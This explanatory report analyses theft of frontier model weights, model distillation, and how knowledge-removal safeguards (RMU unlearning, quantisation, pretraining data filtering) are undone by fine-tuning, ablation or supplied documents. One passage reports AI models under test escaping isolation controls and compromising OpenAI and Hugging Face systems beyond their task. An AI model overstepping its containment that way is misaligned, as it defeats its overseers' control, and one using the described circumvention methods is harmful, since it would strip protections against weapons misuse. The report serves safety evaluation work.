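| Rate at which data leaves | No compression | 16-fold | 100-fold |
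|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 14 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |

Compression leaves less time to detect a theft. xAI says it took 17 days to notice an engineer's copying. If detection took that long here, an uncompressed transfer at 1 megabyte a second would still have about six days to go, while one compressed sixteenfold would have finished on the second day.

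Developers can tighten the limit only so far. To make a hundredfold-compressed copy take 23 days again, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 10 kilobytes a second, which would probably interfere with sending answers to users. Trying to detect the compression may be more promising, because the thief has to run a large and unusual job on the developer's own hardware before the data leaves.

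The study also tested defences, including making weights harder to compress and harder to find. The cheapest effective one was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark like the one in Miqu. It might deter a company planning to sell products built on a stolen model, but an intelligence service that runs the model in secret has little reason to fear it.

### The 2026 break-ins

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how well its defences work. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, then systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging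 Face.

The attacker in this case started inside, which gave it an advantage over a foreign hacker. But a hacker who gets into a company's network must also move from one system to others that should be closed. OpenAI's controls failed to stop that movement in an environment its staff had set up to contain the models.

In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian cybersecurity firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable the leading developers are. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. Companies use such programmes to find flaws before attackers do, so the outcome was better for OpenAI than the headlines suggest. Still, a team of three is much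 closer to the attackers at the bottom of RAND's table than to those at the top.

Neither break-in is by itself evidence that anyone reached OpenAI's weights, because a company can keep its weights behind further controls. But the break-ins do suggest that an attacker doesn't need a state's resources to get through the outer defences.

Anthropic has been more specific about a breach of its own. According to its August risk report, an outside tip led it in April to a handful of contractors at data-labelling companies. They had used a security hole to get a key to Anthropic's service and had run models that their jobs didn't involve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that one of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took model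 weights or breached the core networks.

This may be the same incident as the Discord group's use of Mythos, since the month, the contractors and the two-week period all match. If so, the group could have asked about biology without the usual blocks. But the end of the access fits poorly, because Anthropic reports containing the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, while Fortune wrote that the group reportedly still had access two days after Bloomberg's story.

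### How likely is a theft?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights, so past cases offer little basis for estimating the risk. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that criminals have not stolen weights, since they would tend to sell or publish what they stole, or demand a ransom for it. It is much weaker evidence about states, because an intelligence service would try to keep a theft secret, and a developer that discovered it might also have legal or commercial reasons to stay quiet.

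Forecasts don't reliably show when weights will be stolen or how likely a theft is. In *AI 2027*, one of the best-known scenarios, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027. The scenario assumes that in 2026 the leading company is still working towards SL3 and that protection against states is a distant prospect, which is very close to what the Financial Times reported. This match doesn't make the date of the theft reliable, because the scenario is one detailed story about how events might go, not an estimate of probability.

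The security ratings are probably a better guide, though they cover only the companies' defenses. They suggest that a capable state that made the theft a priority would have a good chance of succeeding. It is much harder to know from outside how many states have made it a priority. The incentive is strong, since the weights contain most of what a developer's spending on training has produced. A state may also want more than the weights. In the same week as the ratings, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten current encryption, according to Faisal. A spy who got into such a company might go for its research files first, and removing knowledge from a model would not protect those.

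### Copying a model through its public service

A competitor can also get much of a model's value through distillation. It sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The competitor needs no access to the weights, only accounts on the public service.

The method works because a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. Suppose the teacher gives answer y to question x with probability T(y|x), and the student gives it with probability S(y|x). The copier collects answers from the teacher and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely, which means lowering the average of −log S(y|x). With enough answers, that average approaches

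H(T) + KL(T‖S).

H(T) measures how varied the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on the student. KL(T‖S) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. Training on plain text answers therefore moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, even though the copier never sees the teacher's probabilities. In practice the match is partial, because the student learns about the kinds of questions the copier asked, and a small or poorly trained student can't fully match a much stronger teacher.

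In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the labs it accuses of copying its models. These are a competitor's accusations, but the method is cheap enough that it would be surprising if nobody used it.

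A company that wants a good coding assistant has less need to steal weights because it can use distillation instead. Distillation is cheaper and carries less legal and diplomatic risk than breaking into a data centre, and the company can repeat it with each new release. The developer can counter distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts, but neither measure helps after a theft.

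Distillation is a much poorer way to get dangerous knowledge than stealing weights, because the copier sees only the answers the service lets through. If the classifiers block questions about enhancing pathogens, the student model gets few answers on the subject to learn from. Stolen weights come without that filter. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's two latest lines of models, have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its skill at cyberattacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Fable 5's classifiers block more. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, rather than the imitation of the guarded product they would get by distilling it.

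Distillation may therefore change who still has a reason to steal weights. Commercial rivals can get much of what they want by training on the public service's outputs. The attackers who gain most from theft are those who want what the classifiers block, and knowledge removal is meant to frustrate them.

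## Unlearning after training: the RMU method and how it is undone

Unlearning is attractive to a closed developer mainly because it takes little compute and needs no new pre-training run. The best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), needs 150 to 500 updates, which change only three of the model's layers. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They had closed developers in mind, who could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists.

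Expectations for unlearning were high at first. The Center for AI Safety's project page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, said that unlearning, unlike safeguards that only teach a model to refuse, removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". If that were true, a thief who stole the unlearned weights would get a model without the dangerous knowledge.

### How RMU works

RMU uses two collections of text. For biology, the dangerous collection consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the ordinary one comes from Wikipedia. As a model reads, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, known as the layer's activations. Call this vector h(t) in the original model and h′(t) in the model being changed, both at the same chosen layer. RMU picks a random direction u, keeps it fixed throughout, and multiplies it by a number c to set its length. On dangerous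 text, training minimises

L_forget = average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖²

and on ordinary text it minimises

L_retain = average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖².

The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. L_forget pushes the activations on dangerous text towards one large, meaningless vector, which later layers can't process. L_retain keeps activations on everything else where they were. The altered model writes normally about most things but produces gibberish when a question touches on the dangerous subject.

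Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models that were strong for their size in early 2024. Random guessing would score 25% on both WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

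The small overall drop in MMLU includes large losses in neighbouring subjects. Yi-34B's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and its computer security score from 84% to 46%. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would justify the damage.

RMU held up well in some early robustness tests. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could barely find the right answers, and an automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still failed after 2,500 on the unlearned version. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. They acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They put this attack outside their threat model because a developer that keeps its weights closed can always apply unlearning just before offering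 the model to users. That is reasonable while the developer controls the weights, but a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy.

### What a thief could recover

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they made two other versions, one with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects and one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the model's old answers less likely. They then fine-tuned each of the three versions on ten examples of harmless text that did not overlap with the dangerous material. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

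| Safeguard | Score with safeguard | Score after ten harmless examples | Share of the drop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. On this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three versions recovered fully.

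An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, estimated the direction of the meaningless vector and stopped the model from writing along it. This reversed about 71% of the drop in biology and 45% of the drop in cybersecurity. They took the remainder as a sign that RMU also works at a deeper level. But Łucki and colleagues recovered the remainder too, at least in biology, by estimating a separate direction for each layer. Their biology score was 64.7%, as high as the original model's.

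The choice of harmless text seems to matter. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models stayed well below their original WMDP scores after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Public material closer to the missing subject may work better. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that training on benign, publicly available text raised one unlearned model's average score on WMDP from 1.27 to 6.2. The unlearning method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. A thief can try several kinds of text and keep whichever works, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model is secure.

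Skills came back about as easily as facts when Proud and Fram used the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. Applying RMU to a single layer of Qwen3-8B removed much of the model's ability to write working Perl without much harm to its Python or Bash. In each of five runs, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Editing all 36 layers was harder to control. In one run the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, and in others the model's Bash got worse before its Perl had fallen far enough.

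Proud and Fram's geography tests show that facts can remain easy to recover even after an edit that appears successful. After the deepest RMU edits, the models became much worse at completing statements about places. But when they asked the models a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the models ranked the true one first every time, without further training.

### Compressing the weights to four bits

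Quantising a model can also undo unlearning, and a thief may do it anyway just to run the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods based on gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the methods included a safeguard for the model's other abilities, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. This rose to 83% after the models were quantised to 4 bits per weight.

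The explanation is rounding. Quantising to N bits replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.31. At 4 bits, the gap between rounding levels, Δ, is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay different. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities, but small changes can be lost in rounding. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu calculated in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) that typical changes under several unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gaps between 4-bit values.

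The 83% figure does not hold for every method or subject. On similar book and news tests, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that RMU models retained less of the unlearned text after 4-bit compression, while models treated with several other methods recovered much of it. On WMDP biology, Sadhu and colleagues found that compression restored only a few percentage points with the gradient-based methods they tried.

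*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) traces part of the problem to public unlearning code that keeps the weights in a low-precision format throughout training. Rounding then erases small updates as soon as the program makes them, leaving 83% to 95% of the trained weights frozen. The code behind the Zhang study had this defect.

Developers can probably fix this weakness. Sadhu and colleagues change only the parts of the network most responsible for the unwanted answers, then enlarge any change too small to survive rounding. With their method, compression lowered the WMDP biology score by a further four points instead of raising it. But a thief who can compress a model can usually fine-tune it too, and Sadhu and colleagues did not include resistance to retraining among their criteria for success.

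### Hiding knowledge and deleting it

Most researchers have concluded from these results that RMU and similar methods hide knowledge but leave it in the weights. Fabien Roger, a researcher now at Anthropic, argues that developers should aim to delete the knowledge. Hidden knowledge has the same weakness as refusal training, because each new jailbreak or fine-tuning method may expose it, while deleted knowledge can't be exposed this way.

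Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as deleted when the unlearned weights contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning deletes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the unlearned weights, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

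Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning has removed facts from a large model's weights, so researchers devised a test. The developer makes the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. An attacker then retrains the model on some of those facts and checks its answers about the rest. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help a model guess the date of an unrelated earthquake, so if its accuracy jumps on the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in the weights.

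Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and checking 157 others. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pre-training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when its settings kept the damage to other knowledge within 5%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, though the rate somewhat overstates how much, because a model with none of the knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or about 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

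Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They fine-tuned a model to learn random birth years for made-up people, then used unlearning to remove them. Retraining the model on some of the birth years did not bring back the others. Unlearning can apparently delete some facts, but removing facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning is a poor test of whether it can remove knowledge absorbed during pre-training. Studies that test unlearning only on invented facts probably make it look more durable than it is.

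Roger saw a few possible routes to real deletion. A developer could train a model on false facts about a subject until it could no longer distinguish them from true ones, though the simple version of this failed in his experiments. Researchers might learn to reverse the process that stores a fact during training. Or a developer could filter the training data instead.

Deleting knowledge from a model would not by itself guarantee that the model is slow to relearn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a simple model that learns the target answers in a single training step, even though its internal representation contains no information about them. They also show that two models with identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds, because different weights can implement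 the same function.

This limits Roger's criterion but does not refute it, because the attacker in that construction still needs examples with the right answers. Deletion would force a thief to find the missing knowledge elsewhere, even if teaching it to the model were then quick. That would be a much smaller obstacle for a state weapons programme than for most people who download a leaked model.

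### Defences trained to resist retraining

Other researchers have tried to make recovery slow, whether or not the knowledge is gone. Many of their methods simulate the attack during training. Booster, one of the defences in *TamperBench*, works out how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker, then adjusts the weights to reduce that benefit. TAR, a 2024 method, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. But real attackers can choose different settings from those simulated. Łucki and colleagues noted that TAR stopped some fine-tuning attacks and had no effect on others.

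A simple attack can succeed where the attacks a defence was prepared for fail. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a test of several well-known unlearning methods, including some that their inventors had presented as robust. The attack was plain fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, with 255 others held back for testing. Some methods slowed recovery of the removed knowledge, but only when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was small. None prevented recovery once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. People who fine-tune models routinely try several learning rates, so a defence that works only if the attacker chooses a poor one gives little protection.

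Good scores before an attack can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which tested three models, the methods that seemed most successful at first generally showed the largest recovery in scores on the forgotten subject after retraining. In one exception, gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy was about 26%. Retraining raised its general accuracy to 55% and its score on the forgotten subject by 17 points. Much of that 17-point gain probably came from repairing the damaged model, so recovery doesn't always prove that knowledge was hidden.

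Several defences from 2026 have done better in their developers' own tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a method called BECON to NPO. After retraining on 60 WMDP biology samples, Zephyr-7B scored 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that models recover less knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and historical dates when unlearning targets the less prominent components of their activations. It also finds only small and inconsistent gains from an earlier proposal, which seeks weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the model's behaviour.

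These are real improvements, but the attacks were mild. Sixty samples is a small fraction of the 1,020 questions in the learning-rate study. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* used only 150 fine-tuning updates on WMDP, all at one learning rate. Someone with a stolen model could continue for thousands of updates and start again from the original file whenever an attempt failed. Published results may also fail to replicate. *TamperBench* found no benefit from one published defence, RSN-Tune, even with its inventors' own code.

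No unlearning method has yet held up against an attacker who is free to choose the data and training settings. The newest methods may do better, but no one other than their developers has yet made a determined attempt to break them. For now, the developer of a closed model should assume that anyone able to fine-tune its stolen weights can undo the unlearning.

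## Filtering before training: Deep Ignorance and Anthropic's weapons-data filter

Data filtering avoids the main weakness of unlearning, because a model that never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. Two groups published experiments on this in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models on filtered data, then tried to teach them the material that had been filtered out. Anthropic tested a filter on its own models but did not attack the resulting models.

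### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The filter has to find the documents about biological threats among about 410 million web pages. Its first stage is a blocklist of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues started with 15,231 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as threat-related. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out technical terms from each paper and confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. Documents containing at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms went to the second stage. The rest, more than 90% of the collection, passed the filter without further checks.

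The blocklist is so broad that around half of what it flagged in tests was harmless, though it found 98% of the threat-related documents. The second stage therefore uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to recognise threat-related text. It reads a long document in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low threshold is meant to avoid letting dangerous text through, but it also makes the filter discard a good deal of harmless biology.

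The computing cost is small. Training one model took about

C = 8.32 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of weights (6.86 billion) and D is the number of tokens (550 billion). That comes to 3.14 × 10²². Building both stages and running them over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many. A closed developer would hardly notice the expense. A mistake would cost more, because a developer who discovers after training that the filter missed something has to train again or fall back on unlearning.

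### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They varied only the filtering, so that differences between the models would come from the data.

The "strong filter" used only the blocklist throughout and removed about 8% of the web documents. The "weak filter" also used only the blocklist in the first phase, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared as harmless. The team also replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on plenty of science.

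Deep Ignorance measured dangerous knowledge in two ways. One was a set of WMDP biology questions that excluded those a model could easily guess. The other was a completion test that measured how likely the model found each of the four answers separately, without showing them side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
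| WMDP biology, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Filtering barely changed general abilities, and one score rose. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models' dangerous knowledge as close to chance, which is true of the completion test but overstates the loss of knowledge on multiple choice. There, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered one 9 points above, so weak filtering removed only half of the margin. RMU removed 84% of the margin when Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B.

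Before any attack, then, filtering can look like the weaker safeguard. It also looked weaker when O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking on multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal vectors on dangerous text. The advantage of filtering appeared only when the researchers retrained the models.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

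For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models twice on WMDP's full collection of 24,453 threat-related papers, which came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The longest earlier test in their survey of similar attacks ran for 3,000 steps. They made four attempts on each model, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. The papers were close to ideal material for an attacker because the makers of WMDP had drawn on them to write the test questions.

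Every model's score rose, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models still ended noticeably below the unfiltered one. They plot the final scores without stating them, so the chart shows a gap but no exact rate of recovery. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking did much worse, returning to its original level of dangerous knowledge after a small amount of retraining.

The team also ran the attack with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the papers. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly failed. Łucki and colleagues had reversed most of RMU's effect with ten harmless examples, so the two approaches differ here. The result is also good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than having it suppressed.

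O'Brien and colleagues call this "resistance" and don't expect filtering to hold against unlimited good data. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the training material would be harder to get than the computing power, noting that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But much of that money presumably paid experts to write the questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The training papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

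Rosati and colleagues retested the published models in October 2026 and disputed that filtering had slowed the attack. They enlarged some of the weights in each model's attention layers and shrank the matching ones by the same factor, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. After this adjustment, the filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one in the same number of steps. They concluded that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance.

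That conclusion seems too strong. Their attack lasted about 300 steps, and the filtered model still did worse on questions it had not trained on. Rescaling weights can make a model learn faster, but it can't supply facts the model never saw. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the number of steps in one attack as a fixed property of filtering. Developers may also be able to strengthen the protection by suppressing a subject during pre-training as well as filtering it out, as *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did.

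### What a thief with documents can do

A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge but can still use it when the prompt supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers. They asked the models each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance on the questions alone, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts.

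Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but a thief can remove it by fine-tuning. When the team combined fine-tuning with supplied abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

The most serious gap in filtering as insurance is that a thief who has the right documents can give them to the model instead of retraining it. These documents are often easy to get, because the filter removed most of them from a copy of the public web, and the originals are still online. A stolen model connected to a search tool could find some of them itself.

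O'Brien and colleagues answer that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when a novice can find a paper and can't understand it, because the model can then help by explaining it. Current models can also search repeatedly and compare many papers, which is much more than the 2025 test required.

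The test also made the thief's task easier than it would be in practice, because every question came with the one abstract that contained its answer. Someone working on a weapon would have to know what to look for and notice when a paper was wrong or left out a step. A filtered model might lack the background knowledge to help with that. Even with the abstracts, the filtered models scored slightly lower than the unfiltered ones, perhaps because models combine the text they are given with knowledge from training.

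A state weapons programme already has the papers and people who understand them, while an amateur with a leaked model may have neither. But one expert could compile documents and share them alongside the leaked weights, which would be easier than retraining the model.

The same ability could be useful to a closed developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a restricted database of the missing material. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database, provided the developer stored it separately. The developer would also have no complete original model to guard, whereas unlearning usually leaves one. This arrangement would suit work that mostly involves consulting papers better than work that depends on a researcher's broad grasp of the field.

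### Anthropic's weapons-data filter

Anthropic targeted a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. The method that needed the least compute checked for names on a list. Others used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply written rules, or a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another compared how well two models predicted a document, one of them specialised in dangerous material. If the specialised model predicted the text much better, the document was probably harmful.

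Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first test, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Running Sonnet over all the training data would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned the data with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check.

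Adding the second check made the filter less effective. Models trained on data from the combined filter scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained with no filter, so Chen and colleagues chose the small classifier alone. They suspect the first test was misleading because its documents were a language model's answers to exam questions, which look different from real web pages.

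They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. They describe the models' size only as "medium". On WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%.

Anthropic's headline figure was a 33% reduction. It measures how much of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing was left:

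(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost 33% of the margin, answering about three fewer questions correctly out of every hundred. As a share of the raw score, the reduction was only 9%.

Subtracting the chance level is correct, but the percentage becomes unstable when the starting score is so close to chance. Chen and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.4 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the true reduction could easily be between 28% and 39%. On the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on the full set of WMDP biology questions, from a much higher starting score of 52.8%.

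The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, or in ordinary chemistry and biology, where a filter that removed too much would be most likely to do damage. Results in mathematics varied with the strictness of the filter.

Chen and colleagues recommended measuring how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse by fine-tuning the model or putting information in its prompt, but they left both measurements for future work. Their experiment shows how much knowledge a thief would initially find in the weights, but not how long the removed knowledge would stay missing.

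### What a WMDP score measures

Both groups relied on WMDP, which mostly tests whether a model knows certain facts. It does not test whether the model can plan an experiment, work out why one failed, or guide an inexperienced person through laboratory work. Its developers also chose facts that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon, and cutting the margin by a third doesn't mean the risk has fallen by the same amount.

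Some of the answers can also be guessed from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% in biology. Three open-weight models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the questions, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the others.

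O'Brien and colleagues left the guessable questions out of their main multiple-choice results, but Chen and colleagues don't describe a similar correction. If some of the 5.8-point margin of Chen and colleagues' filtered model came from guessing, their filter removed more real knowledge than the 33% suggests. The effect could be large, because no amount of filtering would remove a model's skill at spotting the likely answer.

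An unsuccessful experiment in the Deep Ignorance study supports the same conclusion. The team had Claude rewrite the threat-related papers with false information and added the results to the filtered models' training. They expected this to lower the models' scores further, but scores on several tests rose, even though false information should not teach a model real biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models more familiar with the field's language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. Some of the apparent recovery after fine-tuning on real papers may have the same cause.

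The Deep Ignorance study probably makes filtering look more effective than it would be in practice, because its blocklist came from the same collection of papers as the test questions. The filter therefore closely targeted the material being tested. A developer who wants to remove real weapons knowledge has no comparable guide. It has to decide which documents matter, and some dangerous information will be in places nobody thought to include.

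Neither study tested offensive cyber skills. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on biology because the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. They also tested another group's models, which were trained without toxic and harmful text. Those models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, probably because rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on rare information. Skill at cyberattacks draws heavily on general programming ability, so filtering may work poorly there too.

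### Would filtering work on a frontier model?

The Deep Ignorance models were small and deliberately undertrained. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, while the stronger open-weight models of early 2024 already scored about 75%. Leading developers also use far more data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 18 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. It also used more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

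A filter that misses 2% of dangerous documents lets more of them through as the collection grows. An English blocklist won't catch a paper in Russian, or one available only as a scan. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on text written by its earlier models. If those models contain the dangerous knowledge, their output needs filtering too, because it could reintroduce that knowledge.

A more capable model might also infer what the filter removed. Its training data would still include textbooks on chemistry and cell biology, and people originally discovered the missing facts starting from similar knowledge. Nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model.

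The trend among small models is more encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering on medical text with models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering resisted retraining better than RMU, and its lead grew with model size, especially when the filter removed single tokens rather than whole documents. But larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training, and even the largest model tested can do very little of the reasoning that might let a frontier model work out the missing knowledge.

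Evidence from models trained on genetic sequences is also incomplete. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that no one knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the share of lost ability that fine-tuning restored is unknown.

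The only account from a leading developer comes from an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse. In 2026 the employee explained publicly why the company had decided against relying on filtering out training data about chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. The employee thought an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Filtering looked even less effective as models became better at doing their own research.

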